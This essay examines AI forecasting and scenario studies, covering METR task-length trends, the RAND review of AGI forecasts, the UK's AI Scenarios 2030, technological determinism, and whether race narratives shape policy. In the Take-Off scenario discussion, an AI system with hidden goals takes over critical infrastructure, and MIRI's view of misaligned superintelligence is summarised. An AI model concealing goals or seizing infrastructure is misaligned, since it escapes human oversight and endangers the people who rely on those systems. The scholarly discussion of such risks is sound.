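METR's figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models were managing tasks of up to 27 hours, on a new, harder set with checkable answers. That month, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

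Those are also forecasts, and the group has revised its own in both directions. By late 2025 its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. Forecasts that have already come due are better evidence. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them and found that nearly everybody had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but his forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was still far too low. He predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

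In a 2025 expert panel that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the members gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. The Brier score, which measures forecast error, is 0.04 for the 81% forecast and 0.49 for the 30% forecast, where lower is better.

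None of this disproves the 2047 date, since the survey asked about every task, including physical work, and events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. But when forecasts on many separate questions miss in the same direction, shared assumptions, which averaging cannot remove, are a better explanation than chance. An author who still uses 2047 as the central date for AI that can do everything should explain what will slow progress.

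The first test, whether the set contained what happened, can be applied only provisionally to Kilian and colleagues' scenarios, because advanced AI in their sense has not arrived. Balancing Act, in which AI improves only a little, already looks wrong. Accelerating Change has Western technology giants pulling ahead but puts advanced AI decades away. In late 2026 the leading public models come from American companies, but they are improving far faster than that scenario assumed. In Emergence, advanced AI arrives early through familiar methods, but the breakthrough comes from a secret Asian programme. The closest match would be a scenario in which advanced AI arrives early in the West. The set lacks one, probably because the clustering grouped early arrival with Asian development.

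### RAND's review of AGI forecasting

In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival until it arrives, so no forecaster has a record on that question. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. It also suggested, from limited data, that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The 2023 survey's average of 2047, 24 years ahead, falls within that range.

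They found little independent checking of the models behind many forecasts. One person or a small team usually builds such a model, and no outside group has systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or try other assumptions. Some inputs, such as how much computation a human brain performs, are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

They therefore advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as dates to plan around. If one source forecasts the early 2030s and another 2047, a ministry would write a scenario for each rather than average the dates. It would then ask what would have to be in place by 2028 for the earlier scenario, and begin with the measures that help in both.

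Sarma and colleagues also rate growth in computing power, investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as robust signals, but not specific dates. That has held up well so far. Someone who noticed in 2024 only that the survey date had moved 13 years closer in a single year would have been better prepared than someone who planned around 2047. However, the ratings reflect the signals' consistency and independence, not their accuracy. Sarma and colleagues admit that forecasters share social networks and incentives, so forecasts from different methods may move together partly because forecasters read one another's work.

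Their claim that it makes limited operational difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 is harder to accept, because an agency that needs two years to pass a law and another to hire inspectors would need all three years to prepare.

### Speed or scrutiny?

The RAND review is grey literature. Its authors produced it quickly, between October and December 2025, and it came out about four months later. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, while the researchers supplied outlines and direction, checked the facts and revised the drafts. They report that the models sometimes invented citations or overstated the certainty expressed in a source, and that each author checked every reference before publication.

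Some errors remained. The summary says that the survey's date for the full automation of labour, 2116, requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question covered only what machines could do. One chapter reports a score of about 85% on the puzzle set ARC-AGI-2, while a table in the next chapter places models well below expert level on it. The table also places models well below expert level on FrontierMath, where they reached 94% five months after publication.

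A patient journal reviewer might have caught the first two problems, although reviewers let through Kilian and colleagues' miscounted conditions and the European panel's doubtful "high consensus". No reviewer could have prevented the third. Even frequent publication may not keep up with AI progress. The yearly *International AI Safety Report* needed two extra updates in 2025 because capabilities had advanced.

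A fast report with visible sources is usually more useful to a minister who has to decide this month than a peer-reviewed article whose answers are two years old. Peer review is worth the wait when the claim is about method, such as whether a game shows that races cause wars, because a flaw in the game's design will still be there in ten years.

Journals could avoid some of the delay by reviewing studies before the data are collected. Many psychology journals already accept papers based on their questions, sample and planned analysis, and then publish the results whatever they are. Under this system, reviewers could have told Kilian and colleagues before the questionnaire was final that the probabilities for three mutually exclusive dates need to add up to 100%.

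## Where can technological determinism enter a scenario study?

If journals reviewed studies before the data came in, referees could also see what each design takes for granted about technology. Bareis and colleagues complained that in almost all of the 81 papers they read, AI progress simply continues, whatever investors, governments or chip makers do. Critics call this technological determinism. The label is easy to apply because it covers several claims:

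- **Arrival:** the technology will come, whatever anyone decides.
- **Effects:** the technology's design settles what it does to society, so two countries that adopt it will end up much alike.
- **Competition:** people could refuse the technology in principle, but their rivals leave them little choice.

These claims can be true or false independently of each other. A trade unionist may think that AGI is certain to arrive and that labour law will decide who gains from it. A general may think that nobody needed to build AGI, but that once one army has it, the others must follow. A critic who accuses a study of determinism therefore has to say which claim the study makes.

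### Dafoe's typology

The political scientist Allan Dafoe published a typology of claims of technological determinism in the journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values* in 2015. He applied the theory to AI in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how people see AI progress.

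Between the 1960s and the 1980s, writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology as a force with a kind of autonomy. Later sociologists and historians closely studied particular inventions, such as the bicycle, and found rival ideas, many dead ends, and nobody who knew at the outset what the final design would be. These "social constructivists" used "determinism" mainly as a criticism.

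Dafoe thinks the two groups were looking at different scales. Someone who reads the letters of one workshop sees choices, while someone who plots transistor density over several decades sees a straight line. Dafoe compares this to the tides. Researchers who knew that wind and thrown stones make waves might laugh at a colleague who noticed that the water is highest when the moon is overhead but couldn't explain why, even though the pattern was real.

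The typology also includes milder claims. People can build political aims into things, as the planners of Paris did with straight boulevards that let cavalry reach a riot quickly. A system can gather momentum, as American cities did when they spread out around the car and became hard to rebuild for walking. Inventions also have unintended consequences. None of these claims implies that a technology's arrival is inevitable. In the first two, one generation makes choices that limit the next.

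### How competition narrows the choice

Dafoe attributes the long-run patterns to military and economic competition. At first, a new technology only gives people another option. If one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, its neighbours must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over time, most of the surviving societies use it, even if many of their members would have preferred not to. Wars are rare, so historians of daily life seldom see this pressure at work, but leaders anticipate it and respond before a war happens.

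The main example is Japan, whose rulers gathered its gunmakers in one place in the seventeenth century and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up firearms, but it kept its old military order for some 200 years. In 1853 an American squadron arrived with steamships and heavy cannon, and its commander promised to return with more. Within about 15 years Japan had a new government intent on industrialising.

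Japan could not hold out against this mechanism forever, but it held out for two centuries, much longer than the decade or two that AI scenarios usually cover. The mechanism is also better at explaining why a useful technology spreads than why anyone invents it. Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined a good deal in modern times, though governments still respond to warnings about falling behind a rival.

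Whether competition forces anyone's hand also depends on what each side stands to gain. Suppose two countries can either race to build advanced AI or hold back. The invented figures show what one of them gets:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Holding back is better whenever p is above 50%, so the outcome depends on trust. But if racing while the rival holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, because a lone winner would dominate the world, then racing is worth 4p + 1 on average and is better whatever the rival does. A study that takes a race for granted assumes either the second set of payoffs or the first with p below 50%, and it should give reasons for its assumption.

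### Questions that assume arrival

Technological determinism can enter through the assumptions a study gives its respondents. Kilian and colleagues' questionnaire, headed *Scenario Mapping*, asked respondents to suppose that AI would "continue to develop and receive investment", with few economic disruptions or other global catastrophes. For several questions on capability, race dynamics, developers and location, it also asked them to suppose that "transformational" AI would arrive or already had.

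Much of this is harmless, because predicting where the first advanced system will come from requires supposing that somebody builds one. The score of 0.78 for development in the United States or Europe means that if such a system is built, it will probably be built there. The answer scale also ran only from 5% to 95%, so respondents could not call any condition certain.

Technological determinism can enter when a study drops the condition "if advanced AI is developed." Kilian and colleagues score pairs of outcomes by averaging their likelihoods. Judging by their figures, the likelihood that AI stays roughly as capable as it is now is about 0.27. Paired with a Western developer building the first advanced system, that outcome would score about 0.52, even though nobody builds such a system if AI stays at that level. The 0.27 may itself be too low, because respondents had just read that some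 of the capability questions assumed transformational AI.

The charge of determinism is strongest for the assumption about investment. People decide how much to spend on chips and researchers, but the instructions fixed this in advance. Respondents could not rate a future in which investors lose patience or a government caps spending on data centres. A finance ministry therefore can't learn anything about such futures from the results, although it is one of the few readers that could help bring them about.

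### Capability as the first axis

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, is a better test because it sorts futures by technology quite openly. Its first edition, which officials and more than 70 experts developed in 2023, started from five uncertainties with two extremes each. That gives 32 combinations. A consistency check left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the new edition the officials kept the method, rewrote the evidence and made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty. They scored each scenario from 1 to 5:

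| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and freely downloadable models are nearly as good as the best. The officials group the five scenarios into three trajectories, according to whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026. That is a reasonable forecast over four years, with the next models already in training, and one can make it without believing in inevitability.

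The officials do not treat the technology's effects as fixed either, as a determinist would. Two of their scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have equally capable machines but different outcomes. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, companies automate most of the work that people can do remotely, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and unemployment reaches recession levels.

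The charge of technological determinism is stronger when applied to what drives capability itself. Progress slows in Slow Burn because computing power and good data run short and current designs reach their limits. In Open Frontier it slows because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Considerable public opposition in Slow Burn keeps AI out of some uses in hospitals, schools and courts, but it does not affect the laboratories' work. Politics can therefore disrupt development by accident and influence how people use the results, but no scenario in the set includes a deliberate decision by a government or electorate to slow development.

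Putting capability first also tends to influence the other scores. The officials say they generally assumed more capable AI would have more users, and they warn that this could be wrong. None of the five scenarios has a capability score of 3 or more and an adoption score below 4, so an official can't use the set as it stands to test a plan against a future in which AI could do most office work but insurers, judges and patients won't accept it.

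The role-play game Intelligence Rising fixes the path of technology more literally, through its predefined technology tree. Players can reach only the kinds of AI that the designers thought of, and no treaty or public campaign can add a branch, so the charge of technological determinism holds on this point. Some fixed order is sensible, since it is hard to imagine nuclear power coming before coal. The tree also doesn't make those kinds of AI inevitable, because teams can stop advancing along it, and in some of the better games they did.

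### Society as a list of impacts

Some studies consider how technology affects society but not how society affects technology. The British officials acknowledge this risk, calling their framing "techno-political" and noting that their six uncertainties do not explicitly focus on social effects. They suggest that users work out the consequences for loneliness, inequality, education and job quality themselves. In their scenarios, however, society also affects technology at least sometimes. Trust, liability law and cultural expectations all affect how far people let AI act alone, and the officials think that trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption.

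The scenarios leave out any response by the British government. This is normal in a test and isn't in itself determinism, because judging whether a policy would work requires a picture of what might happen without it. But the results are easy to misread. The recession-level unemployment in Transformation Economy is what might happen if British ministers did nothing about AI for four years, and a newspaper could easily report it as what AI will do.

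The health department's adaptation of the scenarios shows how users can come to treat an assumption as settled. Its officials took high capability as a baseline and asked how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, rather than whether such AI would exist. They worked with Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. They also no longer listed labour displacement as an uncertainty, and instead examined the workforce as one of the areas AI would affect.

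A health department has little influence over the speed of AI research, so it can reasonably take that speed as given, but leaving out futures with slow progress is harder to defend. A hospital trust that trains fewer radiologists because it expects software to read the scans would be short of radiologists in the Slow Burn scenario, and a test that includes only scenarios with advanced AI can't reveal that mistake.

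### A race taken as given

Rivalry does not always prevail in the British set, since states agree on shared safety standards in Augmented Growth. However, Take-Off, the only scenario with the highest capability, also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. In it, an arms race leads officials to dismiss safety concerns, while an AI system with hidden goals takes over critical infrastructure. A reader can't tell how much of the danger comes from the AI system and how much from the arms race. Five scenarios cannot isolate the effects of six uncertainties, but a version of Take-Off in which the leading states cooperate would have been worth including, because comparing the two would show what cooperation could still achieve at that level of capability.

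The design of Intelligence Rising includes a race, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues name raising awareness of catastrophic and existential risks as one of the game's two purposes. This makes it suitable for teaching about races, but the games are not evidence that states will race.

Planners who assume a rival is racing to build a technology need to keep checking whether it is. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary recalls the letter about atomic bombs that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The letter moved President Roosevelt towards what became the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the bomb before Germany did. Germany never mounted a sustained effort, so the United States was racing alone for much of that time. Roosevelt could not have known this in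 1939, and preparing for the worst may have been prudent.

### A dispute about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) ask why people disagree about whether AI will transform society, leaving aside whether it will do good or harm. They argue that the disagreement is mostly about how history works and much less about AI itself.

"Transformationalists" expect AGI soon and think that it will change society profoundly. Fisher and Severini attribute the strong version of this view, which treats such change as certain, to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They associate the weak version, which treats it as likely, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Weak sceptics accept long-range modelling but expect slower growth. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead.

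Kurzweil took much of his data on the growth of complexity from the physicist Theodore Modis, but the two disagreed about what it showed. Kurzweil saw exponential growth, while Modis saw the middle of an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. The two curves are hard to tell apart in early data. If growth has covered a fraction f of the way to its ceiling, an exponential fitted to the start of the curve overshoots it by a factor of 1/(1 − f). That is 1% too high when f is 1%, 11% too high when f is 10%, and double the true value at the halfway point. Anyone who picks a curve early is therefore relying on a belief about where the ceiling is.

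Predictions that growth will level off and predictions that it will continue without limit have both failed before. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at about 72%. In the United States, internet use has passed 90%. The historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from coal production, expected in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

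Fisher and Severini place a heavy burden of proof on transformationalists, who must answer three questions. Can a machine be intelligent, and could people tell if it were? Does history follow patterns stable enough to extrapolate over very long periods? Will innovations keep outpacing the obstacles to further innovation, so that growth stays exponential? The strongest transformationalists must also be certain of all three answers, and Fisher and Severini consider such certainty closer to faith than to science.

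Kurzweil traces a single accelerating trend back to the Big Bang, and it is fair to ask him to justify it. Most scenario writers can assume much less. A ministry planning for 2030 only has to believe that a few more years of progress are plausible. It can also set aside the philosophical question of whether software truly understands accounts, because an accountant can lose a job to it either way. Sceptics have to justify their assumptions too, since predicting that little will change by 2035 is also a claim about the limits of progress.

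The technical evidence matters more than Fisher and Severini allow. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI trained on human behaviour will not do better than humans at tasks where nobody can say what a good result is. AI has since solved mathematical problems that no human had solved, so progress in fields with checkable answers has not stopped at the human level. Whether AI can outperform humans in management or diplomacy is still an open question, which experiments will help to answer. Fisher and Severini also cite a finding that research productivity, measured as output per researcher, halves about every 13 years, but this matters less if AI can supply thousands of researchers.

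Fisher and Severini also criticize universities. They write that historians and social scientists have mostly dismissed questions about technology over the very long run, and so left them to people in the technology industry, who discussed them without academic review. Fisher and Severini want more philosophers, historians and political theorists in the debate.

### The exchange in a magazine for engineers

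Pascal Zachary's essay is about a related failure. Scholars who study technology agree that society shapes it, yet hardly any public figure talks that way. His main example is an October 2025 video in which US senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could wipe out the working class. Zachary finds it worrying that such a capable politician describes AI as an outside force that people must adapt to.

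The charge of technological determinism only partly fits Sanders, who takes the arrival of powerful AI for granted but not its effects. Sanders proposes a 32-hour week without loss of pay, and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund national health care. If those measures can protect workers, the technology alone doesn't determine what happens to them. But Sanders, at least in Zachary's account, leaves out any say over which AI systems companies build.

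Zachary proposes that scholars take determinist analysis seriously as a thought experiment, since technological systems may constrain people more than constructivist theory suggests. The essay cites Winner, who complained some 25 years ago that constructivist concepts were good for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" for matters still undecided.

In *Acting Upon Us*, a reply in the same magazine, Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write that their field has "conclusively rejected" determinism. They think the idea survives because it serves people who have grown rich and powerful through technology by making their choices look inevitable. When a company dismisses staff based on what AI is supposed to do one day, they argue, concentrated wealth has more to do with it than the technology does. They want people to cultivate "technodiversity", meaning many local ways of developing technology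 instead of a single global path.

The point about job cuts is good, and a scenario writer could use it, since a future in which employers dismiss people because of what they expect from AI differs from one in which AI does the work. But Tudge and Schmitt define determinism as the idea that technology *alone* shapes society, which almost nobody defends. Rejecting that idea does not refute Dafoe's claim about competition.

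The same claim applies to their examples of diversity. In one, artists reprogrammed an industrial robot arm to play with a cat. This shows that people can repurpose a machine, but anyone who wanted such uses to spread would soon have to compete for money. Their other example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a strong model in January 2025 after training it at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. DeepSeek showed that there was more than one way to build a leading model, but it also made such models cheaper to build and therefore harder for any single government or company to prevent.

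### Why planners may assume arrival

Planners who start by assuming powerful AI can reply that preparing for it does not imply that it is inevitable, just as a hospital can rehearse for a train crash without believing that one must happen. On this view, Kilian and colleagues' conditional questions and the health department's baseline are ordinary planning assumptions, and critics who call them determinist mistake a supposition for a claim of certainty.

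Scenario writers can argue that regular trends are evidence. Dafoe points out that the basic methods for training neural networks had little effect for a long time because computing power was too expensive. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could try them, and somebody was bound to notice how well they worked. If that is right, a breakthrough can't come much before the conditions for it exist and is unlikely to come much after. A scenario writer who ignored such regularities in order to respect human agency would mislead readers about what they can change. Dafoe advises people who want to influence history to put their effort where structural forces won't counteract it.

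A study that leaves out rapid progress can also do harm. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly underestimated progress, and officials who relied on them had less time to prepare than they thought.

I find these answers convincing as a reason to include fast progress, but less convincing as a reason to include nothing else. A hospital that plans for a train crash also plans for ordinary days. Whether a scenario should treat the pace of AI as given also depends on who will read the study. Doing so may be sound advice for policymakers in London, but it may be an evasion in Washington, because the US government controls exports of advanced chips and can regulate most of the leading companies.

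### What fast progress up to late 2026 shows

AI has improved about as fast as the bolder transformationalists expected. The UK government cites METR's estimate that the length of software tasks that leading models can handle grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. This is strong evidence against any study that assumed progress would soon stall.

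The smooth trend in AI progress is weak evidence that the progress was inevitable, because somebody had to pay for it. Dafoe calls scaling laws our generation's Moore's law, but a scaling law relates a model's error to the computing power used in training, not to time. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by 11%. Developers then know roughly how much the next tenfold increase will improve a model, but the date of that improvement depends on when, or whether, someone buys the chips. The trend over time looked smooth because budgets also grew quickly. Capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.

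Dafoe's mechanism suggests the reply that no single company chose those budgets freely, since any that held back would have lost customers and staff to the others. Several companies in the United States and China reached similar abilities within months of one another, as one would expect if no individual decision mattered very much. But these companies were not independent. They read the same research and depended on a handful of chip suppliers, and the American ones raised money from many of the same investors. A change in these shared conditions, such as a tax on large data centres or a collapse in share prices, could have slowed several of them at once.

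Nobody can say with confidence how much later the same AI systems would have appeared if investment since 2023 had been half as large. Cheaper chips might have made them possible eventually, as Dafoe's account of neural networks implies. But the delay could have been five years, long enough to train inspectors, pass laws and negotiate a treaty. A scenario study can accept that powerful AI was always likely to come at some point and still treat the date as partly a matter of policy.

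## Do published futures help to bring themselves about?

Investors and ministers read forecasts, so if the date of powerful AI depends partly on how much people spend on it, publishing a predicted date can change when it arrives. Performativity is the capacity of a statement about the future to change the future it describes, which can make the statement more or less likely to come true.

A forecast can attract the money or rivalry that makes it come true. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. From the 1990s, the chip industry wrote joint roadmaps setting out what suppliers had to deliver, and by when, to keep up with that prediction. A warning can fail to come true because people act on it. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers storing only the last two digits of the year would fail in 2000. Companies and governments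 spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong, and people still argue about how much of the work was necessary.

A forecast's accuracy does not show whether publishing it made the event more or less likely. Suppose two superpowers have a 20% chance of racing to build AGI if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point to the real chance. A forecast of 40% will then be correct, because 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. Now suppose the chance is 60% without a forecast, and each point subtracts half a point because the forecast alarms officials. A forecast of 40% is correct again, because 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. The first forecast doubled the chance of a race and the second cut it by a third, but on average they would get the same Brier score.

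One paper rarely has enough influence to bring about the future it describes, so researchers usually study visions that many people share. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, calls these sociotechnical imaginaries: "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario is one author's illustration of something to avoid, so it is not an imaginary. The belief that a nation must lead the world in AI comes much closer, since ministries budget for AI leadership and presidents give speeches about it.

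### What four governments wrote

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, looked for such visions in 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, dated 2017 to 2021. They chose documents that a government had officially labelled an AI strategy and that contained some policy measures, from China's national development plan to a speech by President Macron.

They used interpretive discourse analysis, which meant reading each document closely, grouping the recurring themes, and working out how the themes fitted together into a story. In all four countries, the story was much the same. It held that AI is a historic upheaval that will come anyway, and that a country that falls behind its rivals will lose wealth and security. It also held that national leaders must take charge because nobody knows whether the results will be good or bad. Bareis and Katzenbach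 point out that this call for leadership is in tension with the claim that AI is inevitable, because a force that nobody can stop leaves leaders little to decide.

The countries differed in what they wanted AI for:

| Country | Documents | Why it must act | What AI is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | AI is "a new focus of international competition" | Social order, including early warning of threats to stability |
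| United States | 5 | Armed forces without AI could not defend the country | Growth through free markets, and stronger American workers |
| France | 3 | The revolution "is happening today" | Health, clean transport and protection from an Orwellian state |
| Germany | 3 | "The fast beat the slow" | Manufacturing, with ethical safeguards |

Bareis and Katzenbach infer that these visions help to create the futures they describe. Once a government has announced a vision, it funds research and passes rules to match. Laboratories and companies come to depend on the money, and politicians lose face if they abandon the vision, so an option becomes a promise and then a requirement. In the body of the article, they write that this "might even lead to lock-in effects", and they expect resistance and unforeseen obstacles. In the abstract, they state without qualification that the strategies "yield a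 performative lock-in function".

The evidence supports only the cautious version. Their analysis concentrates on how governments argue in the documents, not on funding or regulation, so it cannot show that a government kept a programme going because of what it had promised. They also observe that strategies change with governments, as happened in the United States after the 2016 election. It happened again in 2025, when Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The aim of leading the world in AI survived each change of president, but a country with the largest AI companies would probably want that without any strategy document. The economy may also shape what governments write, since Germany already had many factories when its officials wrote about AI in manufacturing.

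### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper, compared one text from each of three camps in the debate about AI risk:

- **Existential-risk advocates:** *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants an international "off switch" for its development.
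- **Accelerationists:** *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes that more technology can solve any material problem and that regulation gets in the way.
- **Critical AI scholars:** the research philosophy (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants technology to serve marginalised communities and defends the choice not to build harmful systems.

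Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each text describes, who gains and loses in it, what role science plays, and how much people can still change. They found determinism in all three. MIRI treats catastrophe as virtually certain without drastic international action. Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory but sees free markets as the only road to prosperity. DAIR expects AI to reproduce existing inequalities unless communities organise against it.

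This is a mild sort of fatalism, because each text describes what will happen *unless* people act. A doctor who tells a patient that she will die without an operation is not a fatalist. MIRI's text is better read as a warning meant to get governments to prevent what it predicts. Oldenburg and Papyshev report a stronger fatalism among some critical scholars, who suggest that AI's harms are too deeply embedded for governance to help, but DAIR's call for community action suggests that DAIR does not share this view.

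Three texts are enough to show that a prominent voice in each camp can reason like this, but not how common the reasoning is, particularly as people write manifestos to rally supporters and so tend to leave out their doubts. The texts also don't show that any official was persuaded. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a "snapshot" and leave the question of how such ideas reach policymakers to later research, perhaps with interviews.

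They nevertheless write that these narratives are increasingly "materializing in state policy". One of their examples is Biden's 2023 executive order, which applied extra rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The MIRI text they analysed dates from 2025, so it cannot have influenced that order, although older versions of the argument could have. Officials may also have chosen computing power simply because companies can measure it before a model is finished.

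### Can a story start a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge made the most worrying argument about performativity in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). It concerns the story that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and that the winner will dominate the world. He concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

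Writing with Kristy Loke in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh describes a Chinese government that mainly wants to spread AI through its economy and shows no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. In his argument, American companies are racing one another rather than China, but they invoke China when they lobby for weaker regulation and more energy. If American officials believe that China is racing, they will restrict trade, neglect safety and avoid cooperation, and Chinese leaders may then decide that they have to race after all.

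The claim about China's present aims has fairly good support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, reports that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths" for general AI, but this does not amount to a crash programme, although published plans would not reveal a secret one.

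There is much less evidence for the last step, in which American talk changes Chinese behaviour. Transformer reports one anecdote, from a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The American government's AI Action Plan of that year opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant said that this made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. That is plausible, but it is one person's remark about a debate, and no Chinese decision has been traced to the American declaration.

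Others reply that the rivalry has causes of its own. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) attributes two races, one between companies and one between superpowers, to the rapid development of AI itself. Rendall and colleagues, who share Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts that China is racing, also warn of a security dilemma, in which the mere possibility of a decisive advantage makes each state fear the other. China set itself the goal of leading the world in AI in 2017, and according to Transformer, American fears of losing began with that announcement. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves accept that competition over AI is inevitable for now. They object more narrowly to the idea of a single finish line, after which the loser cannot recover.

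The two-country game in the discussion of determinism helps to show when a story could matter. With the first set of payoffs, holding back was the better choice as long as the rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. If stories about a determined rival lower officials' estimate of that chance from 60% to 40%, the stories alone can start a race that neither country wanted. With the second set, in which a lone winner dominates the world, such stories make no difference. Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics therefore need to show that a lone winner really would dominate the world, not only that the two countries distrust each other.

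Einstein's 1939 letter about atomic bombs is a partial precedent, but fear of Germany was not the only cause of the American bomb programme. The first American grant was only $6,000, and large-scale development followed a 1941 British technical report that concluded a bomb was feasible.

### Has a published future changed a decision?

To show that a published future changed a decision, a researcher would have to establish that the decision-makers knew of it, that they then acted differently than they otherwise would have, and that the change was not due to something else, such as lobbying or profit. The known cases for AI are all weak, and none involves a scenario from a peer-reviewed journal.

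Many writers attribute decisions to talk about AI's future without ruling out other causes. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) presents Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project, as a product of hype about AGI and the need to stay competitive. But companies may be building data centres because they expect customers to pay to use them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation, and quotes several of them talking this way. The quotations show how politicians defend the policy, but they may have chosen it for other reasons.

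The American controls on chip exports of October 2022 are a better candidate. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had warned in 2021 that the country was unprepared for China's progress in AI, and had recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Citing reporting by WIRED, Transformer links the controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. This gives a route from the report to the policy. It doesn't show that the report mattered, because people who already favoured controls could have pressed for them without it. (Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed one of the think tanks in the story.)

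The later history of the controls is a reason to doubt the whole approach, because the story of a race with China can justify both withholding chips and selling them, and so does not explain either policy very well. Biden's officials used the race to justify withholding chips. Under Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the way to win was to have the world, including China, run on American technology, and the government has since allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

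At least one forecast has attracted investment. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted a decisive contest with China and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He soon launched a hedge fund of the same name, which reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. That sum is less than 1% of what American companies are spending on data centres, and buying a power company's shares does not by itself build a power station. Other forecasts have attracted no money. In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, but one official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

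Detailed scenarios do reach people in power. Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read "AI 2027". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that this scenario predicts a race between the United States and China without endorsing one. That Vance read it does not show that he acted on it.

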